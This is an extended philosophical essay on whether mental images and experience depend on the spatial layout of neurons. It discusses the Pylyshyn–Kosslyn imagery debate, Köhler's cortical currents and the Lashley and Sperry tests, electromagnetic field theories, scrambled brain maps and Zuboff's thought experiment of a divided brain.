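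But real space explains less than Pylyshyn's argument implies. Even if the cells lie in a row on a surface, a long nerve fibre could carry a signal directly from A to F. The signal has to pass through B, C, D and E only if each cell sends signals no farther than its neighbours. With that wiring, it has to pass through them wherever the cells lie, as the dot did in the scrambled ring.

There is a third possibility between real space and an array that a program can read in any order. In *Functional versus real space* (2003), a commentary on Pylyshyn's article, the philosopher Verena Gottschling argues that he has refuted only the usual example of functional space, the array. She suggests that nonspatial relations might represent spatial ones if they obeyed the same constraints by their own nature. Pylyshyn agrees that he has not ruled this out, but warns that it is hard to say what makes a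 system a genuine analogue of space. Lehar's scrambled voxels seem to be the kind of case she has in mind, since their wires limit which voxels can affect which others.

### Kosslyn turns to the brain

Kosslyn accepts that scanning times cannot settle the question of format. In a commentary published with Pylyshyn's article, he, William Thompson and Giorgio Ganis cite John Anderson's 1978 proof that a theory with one kind of representation can always match a theory with another kind, if the processes that operate on the representation change to compensate. The ring of four cells was a small example, since a Fourier code with a suitable rule behaved like the original dot. Kosslyn and his colleagues conclude that theorists need facts about the brain to limit what they may assume.

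Their evidence concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. V1 is laid out like the retina, so neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring places in V1. In 1982 Roger Tootell and colleagues trained monkeys to stare at a pattern of flashing lights while a radioactive sugar collected in the most active parts of the brain. The sugar left a recognisable copy of the pattern in V1.

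Kosslyn and his colleagues say that the connections from V1 to later areas preserve this order, although each later cell responds to a larger part of the view. The brain is therefore wired to "read" the layout, and nobody has to stipulate which points are neighbours. They add that, as in ordinary vision, no inner person has to look at the image.

They also cite evidence that imagery uses these areas. They knew of 21 imagery studies that used fMRI, a scan that tracks blood flow, and 15 of them found activity in V1 or the area next to it. In an experiment by Klein and colleagues, people imagined a chequered bow tie either upright or on its side. Imagining it upright produced activity along the strip of V1 that maps the vertical midline of the view, and imagining it on its side produced activity along the strip for the horizontal midline, much as seeing the shape did. In another experiment,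 magnetic pulses to the back of the head disrupted imagery and perception equally.

Pylyshyn answers that activity in a map doesn't prove that the brain uses the map's layout to produce the results of imagery experiments. He discusses a 1995 study in which Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to imagine objects at different sizes. When the images were larger, the activity was farther forward in the visual cortex. The picture theory was meant to explain why people find details faster in a large image. That explanation requires a larger image to cover more cortex, so a change in the location of the activity doesn't support it.

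Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis reply that a centimetre of cortex represents a wider part of the view farther forward in V1. They argue that how later areas interpret the activity matters, not how large it looks to an outside observer. This is a fair point about vision, but it means that distance across the cortex no longer measures distance in the image. Pylyshyn accuses picture theorists of a "shell game", in which they use a literal display to make predictions and then retreat to saying that only how the brain reads it matters.

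He also points out that people take longer to scan greater distances in depth, although the map in V1 is flat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people blind from birth show the scanning effect too. They probably use imagery based on touch, which a map of the retina could not provide. Two unrelated mechanisms would be unlikely to produce such similar results. Tacit knowledge of how long it takes to move across a space would explain both, but so would a spatial system that serves both sight and touch.

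Other experiments tested whether people can see something new in a mental image. Chambers and Reisberg showed people an ambiguous drawing, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, for five seconds. Nobody found the second interpretation in their mental image in any of 55 trials, but most soon saw it once they drew the image on paper. In later experiments, people could reinterpret images in some conditions, and Kosslyn and his colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of working memory. A picture that fades before anyone can study it might well be hard to reinterpret, so this evidence counts more against a stable inner picture than against a depictive format.

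### Is V1 needed for imagery?

Researchers still disagree about what V1 contributes, a question that *Stronger Short-Term Memory, Larger Hippocampi and Area V1* describes as unresolved. Researchers usually take V1 activity in healthy people to predict how vivid an image will be. But a clinical study found that imagery did not need early visual cortex, though it did need the left fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps us recognise objects.

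These findings conflict only if whatever makes an image vivid is also necessary for having one. V1 might add strength or detail to an image that other areas can produce alone. The same article reports a 2015 study in which people with a larger V1 had more precise but weaker imagery. The review *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* also links differences in people's imagery to the structure and function of V1, but attributes imagery itself to widely distributed networks that overlap with those for perception.

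Recent work also separates imagery of objects from imagery of space. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* describes a 2026 meta-analysis of 46 brain-scanning experiments by Hawes and colleagues. Imagery of objects mainly engaged the left ventral pathway, which runs along the lower part of the brain and includes the fusiform gyrus. Spatial imagery engaged the dorsal pathway, which runs up towards the parietal lobe, in both hemispheres. The article also describes a 2023 study in which the angle of an imagined pattern was easier to detect from activity in part of the parietal lobe than from activity in V1.

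Scanning from a church to a beach looks like a spatial task, so these results make it less likely that V1 represents the distances in an imagined map. They don't rule it out, because a meta-analysis can miss activity that occurs only in some tasks. Kosslyn and Thompson had suggested in 2003 that V1 becomes active when a task requires attention to detailed shape. The results also don't rule out a map elsewhere in the brain. The parietal lobe has at least one, although David Ingle, another commentator on Pylyshyn, notes that it arranges cells by the direction of the eye movements associated with them, not by the retinal position of what they respond to.

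Kosslyn's later theory can accommodate much of this, because it no longer puts the image in V1 alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the visual buffer becomes a set of retina-like maps in several brain areas that work together as one. Within each map, neighbouring points of the image are close together in the brain. But one map may handle colour and another motion, and only connections between them join an imagined car's colour to its movement. So even the version of the theory that relies on real space in the brain divides an image into several pieces.

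### What makes two cells neighbours?

An array can reproduce the behaviour of a spatial image, since a program that moves along the row cell by cell takes longer to reach the beach than the tree. Whether the array explains anything about space depends on why the program visits the cells in that order. The programmers chose the order in Kosslyn and Shwartz's model, while people's knowledge of real maps determines it in Pylyshyn's account of the scanning experiment. In a brain, the wiring might determine the order, which would explain more because the wiring limits what the brain can do whether or not anyone thinks of it as a space.

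Relocation therefore has an advantage over addressing. The wires still fix which of Lehar's voxels are neighbours, but in the six-cell array, which cells are neighbours depends on the program. When the program goes along the row, A has one neighbour, B. When it goes through the addresses, A has two, D and F, and when it jumps, no cell is closer to A than any other. One could reply that a running program is also physical and limits what a computer does, which raises the question of whether looked-up connections are as real as wires.

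None of this settles whether anyone would experience the space that the array represents. To explain how people with damage to V1 can have vivid images, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis suggest that the experience may arise outside the depictive maps, in areas that receive signals from them, when visual memories in the temporal lobe become active. Pylyshyn finds this puzzling, because picture theorists use the properties of the maps to explain what people do with the image they experience. If the experience does arise in those other areas, the layout of the maps could affect which information reaches them without being part of what the person experiences.

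Anyone who thinks the array explains an experience of space has to say what happens to that experience when the program changes. Suppose the computer switches from reading the cells in row order to reading them in address order. No stored number has changed, but A is now next to F. If the experienced church would now be next to the beach, the experience depends on the program as well as the array. If the church would stay where it was, something other than the program must determine its position, and the array alone cannot do this, since it does not determine which of its cells are neighbours.

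## Cut, displaced and disordered maps in real brains

Brain tissue conducts electricity, so cells can affect one another through the fluid between them as well as through nerve fibres. If a surgeon moved the cells and rerouted every fibre to keep the same connections, the electric currents in that fluid would still change. That might alter experience, depending on what role the currents play in the brain.

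### Köhler's currents

According to Neisser's *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), Köhler held that the brain process with the same structure as what we see consists of electric currents in the visual cortex. These currents would spread through the tissue, across the boundaries between neurons.

Köhler called the structure in the brain a "functional order". He thought it was made of currents, so it would depend on physical layout, as a wave in a continuous medium does, even though the term sounds like Lehar's functional isomorphism.

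Pockett (2000), in *The Nature of Consciousness*, reprints a summary of Köhler's theory by Karl Lashley, the psychologist who tested it. According to the theory, signals from the eye excite the cortex in a pattern that preserves which points on the retina are neighbours. Nerve impulses raise the electrical potential where they arrive, and more impulses per second raise it further. Current then flows between places at different potentials. Köhler assumed that the tissue conducts about equally well everywhere, so a change at one point alters the flow throughout the field. A dense, continuous current corresponds to a figure, and a sharp change in the current corresponds to its outline. These fields would be large. An object 12 degrees wide, about the size of a saucer at arm's length, would produce a region of high potential covering some 2 square centimetres on each side of a rhesus monkey's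 visual cortex.

A row of four patches of cortex shows why scrambling would matter. Suppose a bright bar excites patches 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, and the incoming impulses hold the four potentials at 10, 10, 0 and 0. The current from one patch to the next is

I = (V − V′)/R

where V and V′ are the two potentials and R is the resistance between the patches. If R is 1, the three currents along the row are 0, 10 and 0. The only sharp change is in the middle, where the bar ends.

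Rearranging the patches in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, with every nerve fibre still attached to its patch, would change the potentials along the row to 10, 0, 10 and 0. The currents would become 10, −10 and 10, where the minus sign means the current flows the other way, so one edge would turn into three. The bar should look the same as before if only the fibres matter, but it should look like stripes if Köhler was right.

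Köhler looked for evidence of the currents in people's visual perception. A current can change the conductivity of the material it flows through, which changes the path of the next current. He therefore expected that staring at one figure would distort or shift the figures people saw afterwards. He and Hans Wallach found such effects, known as figural after-effects, and experiments in the 1940s also found them in the perception of depth and bodily movement. Neisser considers them a real discovery but doubts that Köhler's theory is the best explanation. Cells that respond less after long use could produce similar shifts without any current passing between them.

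In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held tried to detect the currents with electrodes on the scalp, over the visual cortex, while people watched an object move back and forth. With eye movements controlled, the current changed direction in step with the object. Köhler later recorded similar currents from the human auditory cortex, and researchers also found them more directly in the cortex of cats.

He never proved that the currents play the role in perception that his theory gives them. Recordings alone could hardly have proved it, because active nerve cells produce currents whether or not those currents affect anything. A better test would disturb the currents and leave the nerve cells alone.

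### Gold foil, knife cuts and mica plates

Lashley attempted this in two monkeys in 1951, with Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes. In one monkey, they laid four thin strips of gold foil along the surface of the visual cortex. In the other, they pushed gold pins into the cortex at right angles to its surface. Gold conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited Köhler's currents and distorted whatever the monkeys saw.

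Before the operation, the monkeys had learned to find food by choosing between two metal plates. One pair was red and green, another had stripes and a diamond, a third had an S and a cross, and the last had dots in the shape of a diamond and dots placed at random. Lashley tested the monkeys once, as soon as they recovered from the anaesthetic. They did about as well as before, and they could still find food in plain view, although the monkey with the pins occasionally missed a small piece in a cup. Lashley concluded that electric currents of Köhler's kind are not important for how the brain combines information.

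Some of the tasks tested a theory about spatial layout better than others. Red and green look different whatever happens to shapes, and an S and a cross would look different even if both were bent. But the monkeys had no time to get used to a new appearance, so their success is evidence against a drastic change in how the patterns looked, and weaker evidence against a small one.

Pockett objects that Lashley never measured whether the gold had disturbed the currents. She also criticises him for testing each monkey only once and for not following up the missed food. She defends her own electromagnetic theory, so she has an interest in discrediting the experiment, but the missing measurement is a serious gap. If the gold left the currents much as they were, the monkeys' success is not evidence for or against Köhler's theory.

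The gold may have carried much less current than its low resistance would suggest. The current in brain fluid consists of moving charged atoms, which cannot enter metal. When a weak, steady current reaches the metal, charge can build up at the surface and oppose further flow.

In the 1940s Roger Sperry made many vertical cuts in the part of monkeys' cortex that controls the arm, dividing the grey matter into blocks. In three of the animals he cut one side first and the other about three weeks later. The monkeys' coordination was surprisingly good, and examination of the tissue confirmed that the knife had separated the blocks. Sperry inferred that places in the cortex communicate almost entirely through fibres that run down into the white matter beneath and come up again elsewhere.

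In 1955 he and his colleagues reported similar experiments on the visual cortex of cats that had learned to tell patterns apart. In some cats they sliced the cortex below its surface membrane, cutting the nerve fibres that run sideways through the grey matter. In some they implanted wires of tantalum, a metal that offered currents an easy path, and in others they inserted plates of mica, an insulator that blocked currents. The cats could still tell patterns apart.

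The mica results are harder for Köhler to explain than the gold ones, because an insulator can disturb a current without carrying it. A defender could say that the currents flowed around the plates and kept their overall shape, which is possible if only the large-scale pattern matters. But if enough obstacles can obstruct the currents without visibly affecting perception, the theory no longer predicts much about which disturbances would be harmful.

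Sperry's operations are also the closest case here to Lehar's separated pieces. They suggest that adjacent blocks of cortex can work together through longer connections, without direct contact along the surface. But they don't test relocation, because every block stayed in place.

### Electromagnetic theories since Köhler

Several theorists still think that experience belongs to the brain's electromagnetic field. *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness: opportunities and obstacles* (Hunt, Schooler and colleagues, 2024) brings together recent versions of this view. Under these theories, scrambling might matter because the field may affect what the cells do, and because it may be the experience itself.

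The first reason concerns function. If cells also respond to the field around them, the rule for each part of a system needs an extra term:

xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(xⱼ(t), …, Eᵢ(t))

Eᵢ(t) = Σₖ g(dᵢₖ) xₖ(t)

Eᵢ is the field at part i, and Σ sums the contributions of all the other parts. The distance between parts i and k is dᵢₖ, and g is a number that gets smaller as that distance grows. This is a simplification, since a real field also depends on the shape of the cells and the resistance of the fluid.

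Suppose a cell fires when its total input reaches 1. A nerve fibre supplies 0.9 and an active neighbouring cell adds 0.2 through the field, so the cell fires. If we move the neighbour so far away that it adds only 0.05, the total is 0.95 and the cell does not fire, even though every fibre is intact. Lehar's scrambled block keeps working only if such effects are too weak to matter or some extra device compensates for them.

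Pockett describes two places in the brain where cells influence their neighbours through electric fields. In the goldfish, a group of cells can stop a large nearby neuron, the Mauthner cell, from firing by changing the voltage in the fluid around it. Electrical resistance there is about five times higher than in the neighbouring tissue, which strengthens the effect. In the rat's hippocampus, the activity of some cells makes others nearby easier to excite and more likely to fire together, even when no chemical signals pass between them. Both places have neatly arranged cells or unusually high resistance, so they may not be typical. When Pockett wrote, nobody had done comparable experiments on the cerebral cortex. Neuroscientists have since reported that electric fields in the brain vary with what an animal is holding in memory and are more stable than the activity of individual neurons. They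 have suggested that the fields help to guide the neurons, but the fields' stability alone doesn't establish this.

The second reason applies even if function stays the same. Pockett holds that consciousness is identical with certain patterns of the electromagnetic field in space and time. When someone sees a red balloon float past, one part of the pattern is the experience of red, another of the balloon's shape, and a third of its movement. She thinks that if engineers could produce the right field with hardware in the corner of a room, there would be an experience of middle C there without any neurons. They could test this by putting someone's head in the field and seeing whether the note became part of that person's experience.

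So on her theory, scrambling a brain could change the experience by changing the field, even if an engineer added devices that restored every lost influence. How much the experience would change is uncertain, because not every pattern in the field is conscious. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, admits that the theory had lacked an account of what distinguishes the conscious patterns, and proposes a testable answer. The features that make a field conscious might survive some rearrangements but not others.

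Her evidence is mostly that fields and experiences change together. In *binocular rivalry*, each eye looks at a different picture, and people see first one and then the other. Giulio Tononi, Ramesh Srinivasan and their colleagues made the two pictures flicker at different rates and measured the magnetic field around the head with 148 sensors. When people stopped being conscious of a picture, the power at its flicker rate fell by 50 to 85 per cent. But neurons that fire in step produce a stronger field, so the result fits equally well with the view that experience depends on the firing and the field is a by-product.

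Split-brain patients offer a way to separate the effects of layout and wiring. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. This is almost the reverse of scrambling, because it cuts many of the wires but leaves the halves side by side, with their fields still meeting. If the field joins everything into one experience, the operation should not divide that experience. Yet when Sperry presented things to only one half of the brain, his tests revealed a separation between the halves.

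Pockett replies that outside such tests it is very hard to find any change in the patients' consciousness. She cites later evidence that some visual information still passes between the halves of the brain. This weakens the claim that the operation creates two minds, but leftover nerve fibres could explain the transfer as well as a shared field could. She could also say that the patient has one experience and that the half that speaks lacks access to all of it, but then we could not use the patient's reports to test whether she is right.

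In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, Johnjoe McFadden starts from the idea that consciousness combines many pieces of information. He adds the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that information is physical, and concludes that information can be integrated only if something physically integrates it. He thinks the brain's electromagnetic field does this.

This argument applies more to scattering the parts of a representation than to shuffling them. If the cells change places within one skull, they still contribute to a single field, though its pattern changes. If they end up kilometres apart, their fields hardly overlap, and only the wires connect them. McFadden's premise then seems to imply that the information is no longer integrated, however well the system works. Someone who thinks wires can integrate information will ask why a lasting pattern of influence between the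 cells is not physical enough, since signals in wires are also physical and can make each cell's state depend on the states of all the others.

### Maps that run backwards

A map can also keep its internal order and still mislead the animal. In the early 1940s Sperry rotated the eyes of newts by 180 degrees. The newts then lunged downwards when food was above them, and they did not learn to correct the mistake. Neighbouring points in a newt's view still excited neighbouring points in its brain. But the cells that used to receive light from above now received it from below, and their connections to the muscles had not changed.

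Siamese cats are born with a partly reversed map of the visual field in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a layered structure that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. Kaas and Guillery (1973), in *The Transfer of Abnormal Visual Field Representations from the Dorsal Lateral Geniculate*, describe two layers with a normal map and two others in which some segments of the map are normal and others are reversed. They set out to trace how this arrangement reaches the visual cortex.

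The reversed segments need not cause mistakes. If the fibres leaving them go to the places in the cortex that match their signals, they undo the reversal, and the rest of the brain receives the signals in the correct order. If the fibres run as they would in an ordinary cat, and nothing later corrects or suppresses their signals, the cat should misplace part of what it sees. An anatomist could not tell which would happen from the reversed segments alone.

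### Neighbours with little in common

Many healthy animals have cortical maps that lack order in at least one respect. Cells in V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle. In cats, cells that respond best to the same angle lie together, and that angle changes gradually from one group to the next. In rats and mice, a cell that responds best to vertical edges may sit beside one that responds best to horizontal edges, with no gradual change between them.

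The rodents can still tell edges at different angles apart, so an animal does not need an orderly map of angles to do this, as long as the right cells have the right connections. The comparison with cats is limited because rodents and cats differ in many other ways, including how sharply they see. The rodent cortex is also not completely scrambled, since cells that respond to nearby parts of the view still tend to lie near one another.

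The hippocampus's map of space is even more disordered. Many of its neurons are *place cells*, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's *place field*. Two adjacent cells may have fields at opposite ends of a room, so a map of the room drawn on the surface of the hippocampus would be scrambled.

Someone who knew nothing about the room could nevertheless work out part of its layout from which cells fire together. Suppose a rat runs about while a researcher records five place cells, numbered 1 to 5 in the order in which they lie in the hippocampus. The fields of these cells cover everywhere the rat goes, and neighbouring fields overlap. When the rat is in an overlap, both cells fire. The researcher finds that only these pairs ever fire together:

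1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 1

If we draw a dot for each cell and join the pairs that fired together, the lines form a loop, 1–3–5–2–4–1, so the rat has been running round a closed track or an obstacle. No two cells in a pair are adjacent in the hippocampus. If cells 4 and 1 had never fired together, the lines would have formed an open chain, 1–3–5–2–4, and the rat would have been in something like a corridor.

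Groups of three or more cells that fire together help to distinguish a track from an open floor. Suppose the same cells cover an open floor, and all five fields overlap at one spot near the middle. All five cells will fire together when the rat crosses that spot. The researcher fills in the triangle between the dots of any three cells that fire together, and does the same for larger groups in higher dimensions. This fills the hole in the loop. The figure built from the groups has the same number of holes as the real space if each field, and each region where fields overlap, is a single patch without holes.

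As with the ring of four cells, the loop of five can be turned or reversed, so there are ten ways to match the cells to places round the track. The list also does not show whether the track is one metre long or ten. With many cells, and a count of how often each group fires, a researcher could also estimate which places are closer together.

We are less certain how the rat's brain uses any of this. The researcher relies on a record of which cells fired together over several minutes, and playback could produce the same record. For the rat to use the layout, cells with overlapping fields must affect one another or the same later cells, so that activity in one changes what the animal does next. Connections that strengthen when two cells fire together would provide these links, wherever the cells are.

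### Why most maps are orderly

If a jumbled hippocampus works, there must be some reason why so much of the visual cortex is in order. A common explanation is that order saves wiring. Nerve fibres take up room and use energy, so an animal does better if cells with many connections between them lie close together. We can write the total length of the fibres as

L = Σ wᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the number of fibres between cells i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The explanation predicts that brains arrange their cells so as to keep L small.

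In the imagined map's row of six cells, if a fibre joins each cell to the next and the cells lie in order, L is 5. With the same connections but the cells at the scrambled positions 2, 6, 5, 1, 4 and 3, L is 4 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 13. In a row of n cells in random order, each fibre is on average (n + 1)/3 times as long as in an orderly row, or about 334 times as long for a thousand cells.

In vision, cells that represent neighbouring points often need to work together, for instance to find an edge that runs across both, so an orderly map of the retina keeps the wiring short. Grouping cells that prefer the same angle would also shorten the wiring if they connect mostly with one another. If cells connect about equally to cells of every preference, grouping them doesn't shorten the wiring, and the mixed arrangement in rodents is no worse. Place cells may be a similar case, because the hippocampus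 has to form new combinations of them when the animal enters new surroundings, and no fixed arrangement could keep the wiring short for every combination.

This supports Lehar's claim that an orderly layout matters only for efficiency, as long as the longer fibres still deliver their signals on time. A signal travelling at 0.3 metres a second takes about 3 milliseconds to cover a millimetre and about 330 milliseconds to cover ten centimetres. Faster fibres could make up for the distance, but they are generally thicker and take up still more room.

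### What people report

These experiments show what the animals can tell apart but not how things look to them, whereas people can at least describe a change in how things look.

Some people who had a squint in childhood have *strabismic amblyopia*, in which one eye is healthy but sees poorly because of how the brain processes its signals. When these people look at straight stripes through the weaker eye, many report lines that are bent, broken or jagged.

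Some researchers blame disordered connections. A signal from one point on the retina may reach a cortical cell whose activity the rest of the brain treats as coming from a different point. A few such errors among the signals from a straight line would make it look crooked. This disorder differs from that in a rodent's cortex, where neighboring cells have different preferences but each can have the right connections.

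The rival explanation is that too few cells respond to the weaker eye. Suppose a row of ten evenly spaced cells has to represent a pattern with nine stripes across the row. Each cell registers only how bright the pattern is at its own position. Those ten values are exactly the same as for a pattern with a single broad stripe across the row, since

cos(2π × 0.9n) = cos(2π × 0.1n)

for every whole number n. Later areas therefore cannot tell the two patterns apart. A photograph of a finely striped shirt sometimes shows broad wavy bands for the same reason. On this account, the connections could be in perfect order.

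Testing with stripes of different widths could help show whether the weaker eye's errors come from too few cells or from misplaced connections. Too few cells should cause trouble mainly with fine stripes, while misplaced connections could also make stripes look bent even when they are broad enough for the remaining cells to register properly. Both faults might occur in the same person. Either way, the errors affect what people can do as well as what they see, since someone who sees a straight line as crooked may also misjudge whether two marks are in line.

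Changes to the visual cortex in adulthood can also distort what someone sees. An announcement on the science news website AZoOptics describes BL, a man who is blind in part of his visual field. Neuroscientists at MIT and Johns Hopkins University studied him with brain scans and behavioural tests and concluded that his visual cortex had reorganised. Shapes shown just below the blind area seemed to him to stretch upwards into it. Circles looked like cigars, squares like rectangles, and triangles like pencils.

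A likely explanation is that cells which once responded to the blind area now respond to whatever lies just below it, while the rest of the brain still treats their activity as coming from the blind area. If so, BL's cells stayed in place but began to receive different signals. No human patient described here has had cells relocated while their signals stayed the same.

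## Zuboff's brain divided among separate baths

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Arnold Zuboff imagined scientists who try to pull a human brain apart while keeping all its connections working. A rich young man has a disease that is destroying all of his body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They study paid volunteers to learn which patterns go with pleasant experiences, such as looking through a hole in the ice of a frozen pond, and then produce those patterns in his brain.

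They rely on what they call the neural theory of experience, on which the activity of the nervous system determines whether a person has an experience and what it is like. Some think the experience is this activity, and others think the activity causes it. They agree that the man doesn't need the pond, because a body beside a real pond is only the usual way to produce the activity.

### From wires to recordings

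One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two halves. The scientists plan to replace each broken connection with a tiny wire across the gap. One of them, Cassander, objects that this gives up *proximity*, and that a whole-brain experience may require the halves to touch. The others reply that nothing in the parts of the brain responsible for thought or speech would register whether a signal came through tissue or through a wire. They add that if they attached a mouth to the brain, the man would use it to tell them he was having fun.

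The objection that does stop them is that signals would take slightly longer over the wires, which would garble the pattern. Someone suggests radio, but radio signals take time too. So the scientists fit a cartridge to the cut face of each half, and the cartridge plays a programme of the signals that would have come from the other half. No signal has to cross the gap, so none can arrive late. Cassander warns that this time they are giving up *causal connection*. They answer, as before, that no neuron can register whether its signals come from the other half or from a programme.

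The two halves of the brain lose their functional connectivity when cartridges replace the wires or radio. If a neuron in the left half fails to fire, its targets in the right half receive no signal from it over wires or radio, but with cartridges they receive the signal anyway. Wires and radio are forms of relocation, while cartridges replace the signals between the halves with playback. Neurons within each half still act on one another.

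Someone can accept the wires without accepting the cartridges. Anyone who thinks that only events inside each neuron matter should accept both. But someone else may accept the wires because the halves still act on each other, which they no longer do with the cartridges. If two friends on the telephone were each talking to a recording that happened to fit, neither would notice anything odd, but they would not be talking to each other. So a relation between two things can disappear without a sign of the loss in either of them. The dispute is over whether experience depends on such a relation, and the scientists' question about what the halves could know doesn't settle it.

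The cartridges also weaken their argument about the mouth. With wires, what the man says depends on both halves, so his speech could reveal that one had failed. With cartridges, the half that controls speech would keep describing the pond even if the other half were dead.

### Could the wires have kept up?

The scientists needed cartridges only because the wires were too slow. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, imagines a brain with one neuron miles away but still linked to its old neighbours. He argues that delay would not be a problem, because signals travel much faster through optical fibre than through nerves.

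Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. Suppose that a nerve fibre between the two halves is 10 centimetres long and carries signals at 10 metres a second, which is neither especially fast nor especially slow for a nerve. The time each link takes is its length divided by its speed:

| Link | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve fibre between the halves | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| Optical fibre across a city | 20 km | 0.1 ms |
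| Optical fibre halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 ms |

Across the city, the signal would arrive 9.9 milliseconds too early, so the engineers would have to delay it. Ignoring the time taken by the equipment at each end, they could separate the halves by up to 2,000 kilometres before the signal arrived late. Neurons that normally lie close together leave less time to spare. But even a nerve fibre a tenth of a millimetre long, carrying signals at 0.3 metres a second, takes a third of a millisecond, and light travels about 67 kilometres through optical fibre in that time. Zuboff's scientists wanted the halves in two laboratories in the same city, so they could have kept the connections by replacing whole nerve fibres instead of only bridging the cut.

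They could not have done so with laboratories on opposite sides of the Earth. The signal would then be 90 milliseconds late, and even a straight tunnel through the Earth would not solve the problem, because light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel that far in a vacuum. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1, and each signal adds 0.6, which then halves every 10 milliseconds. If two signals arrive 2 milliseconds apart, about 0.52 of the first remains when the second arrives, so the total is 1.12 and the neuron fires. If the second signal is 90 milliseconds late, almost nothing of the first remains, so the total is about 0.6 and the neuron does not fire. The delay therefore changes what the brain does, whatever one thinks about experience.

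Engineers could avoid this by slowing everything down equally. If signals took ten times as long to arrive and their effects took ten times as long to fade, the total would again be 1.12. The neurons would all fire in their old order, and the gaps between firings would keep the same proportions. A one-second look at the pond would take ten seconds. The man's thoughts would be equally slow, so he could not tell from them that anything had changed, though he would react too slowly to fast events around him. Living cells have their own pace, so this would work better with artificial neurons than with real ones.

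The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has imagined creatures whose detached limbs exchange light signals. If such a creature had always been spread out, it would have no compact brain whose timing it had to match. Light crosses a hundred metres of air in about a third of a microsecond, so the distance would hardly slow the creature down. The limbs would be truly connected, since blocking the light would stop them from affecting one another. With the cartridges in place, Zuboff's two halves couldn't affect each other even from adjoining rooms. Anyone who denies that Schwitzgebel's creature could have a single mind because it is in pieces must therefore object to the distance or the gaps, perhaps because they think experience needs a continuous field.

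### From two halves to a single firing

Once the halves have stopped affecting each other, the scientists see no reason to run them at the same time, so they give up *synchronisation*. One laboratory could run its half on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and each half would still receive all its signals at the right points in its own sequence. The scientists also no longer require the halves to face each other, which gives up what Zuboff calls *topology*, the spatial arrangement of the parts.

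They still say the man could report his experience through a mouth. But if speech needed signals from both halves, a device would have to store Monday's signals until Tuesday, and the order of the words would then come from that device.

Over the next ten centuries, so many people want to help that the scientists keep dividing the brain, until each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. Without giving it much thought, the attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order. One attendant, Spoilar, replaces his worn-out neuron with another of the same type. This gives up *neural identity*, which seems harmless, since a living cell is always replacing its own matter.

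Then someone breaks a neighbour's bath, and the neighbour asks to use Spoilar's neuron. Spoilar realises that the neuron can replace the lost one without being moved, because position does not matter. By the same reasoning, one neuron could do all the firing for every neuron of its type. That neuron could not register how often or in what order it had fired, so it would need to fire only once. Neurons in people's heads already fire, so every possible experience already has all the neural activity it needs.

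A second attendant, also called Spoilar, gives up *neural context*. He connects his neuron into the middle of a chain of others and finds that it can still fire at the right moment for the man's experience, whatever the rest of the chain is doing. Later he notices that every attendant's head contains billions of neurons, and that at any moment some of them must be firing just as the programme requires. The pattern is therefore already occurring in their heads, and the baths are unnecessary.

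The first Spoilar's argument fails because it throws away information. A tiny brain might have two neurons of different types, A and B. If exactly one of them fires at each of ten ticks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so choosing one takes 10 bits. Both neurons fire at least once in 1,022 of these patterns. If we record only that A and B each fired, we can't tell those 1,022 patterns apart. By Müller's postulate, one firing of each neuron therefore doesn't carry enough information to determine which of 1,022 different experiences occurs. The scientists started from the theory that the pattern of activity determines the experience, but they end up with the same activity accompanying every experience, so it can't determine which one occurs.

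In their reflections on *The Story of a Brain*, Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter similarly argue that if Spoilar were right, publishers could print the alphabet once instead of printing books. They also describe a man who claims to have an exact copy of Michelangelo's *David* at home, but what he has is a block of marble that he hasn't "unpacked" yet.

They also consider where the cartridges' contents would come from. Cartridges that supplied television sets with realistic news and drama on ten channels would have to rely mostly on film of real events, because nobody could make up so much convincing material. Whoever programmed the cartridge for the right half of the brain would likewise need to know what the left half would have sent. If they got this from an earlier recording, the left half did influence the right half's signals, but only when the recording was made. Dennett and Hofstadter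 admit that such points only weaken Zuboff's argument, because they make the cartridges much less simple than they sound but don't show that a brain fed by cartridges would feel nothing.

### A theory that undermines its own evidence

Zuboff's story ends with an argument against the neural theory. Our evidence that experience depends on neurons comes from observations, such as those of patients with brain injuries. But if a few firings anywhere are enough for every possible experience, the experience of making those observations would occur whether or not brains were as they seem to be. Our experiences would then give us no reason to believe in neurons, or in the theory about them. The second Spoilar concludes that at least some of Cassander's conditions must hold.

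The theory may be true even if nobody could have good reason to believe it. If a note found in a library says that a machine printed every page in the building at random, the note may be right, but then we have no reason to trust it. In the same way, Zuboff's ending shows that nobody could have good evidence for a neural theory that requires none of the relations the scientists gave up. A more careful theory can include some of those relations in the pattern and keep both its evidence and its claim that experience depends on the brain.

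The ending leaves open which relations to restore. Requiring the right order in time rules out the first Spoilar, whose neurons fire only once, but not the second, whose neurons all fire at the right moments. His argument is strongest if a different neuron can supply each firing. A stricter condition would require the same neuron to stand in throughout. If each neuron has an even chance of firing at every tick, a given neuron has about a one in a million chance of matching for 20 ticks, so a billion neurons should include about 950 matches. Over 100 ticks, the chance falls to about one in 10³⁰, and we should expect none. The stricter condition would therefore make accidental experiences very short, but not impossible.

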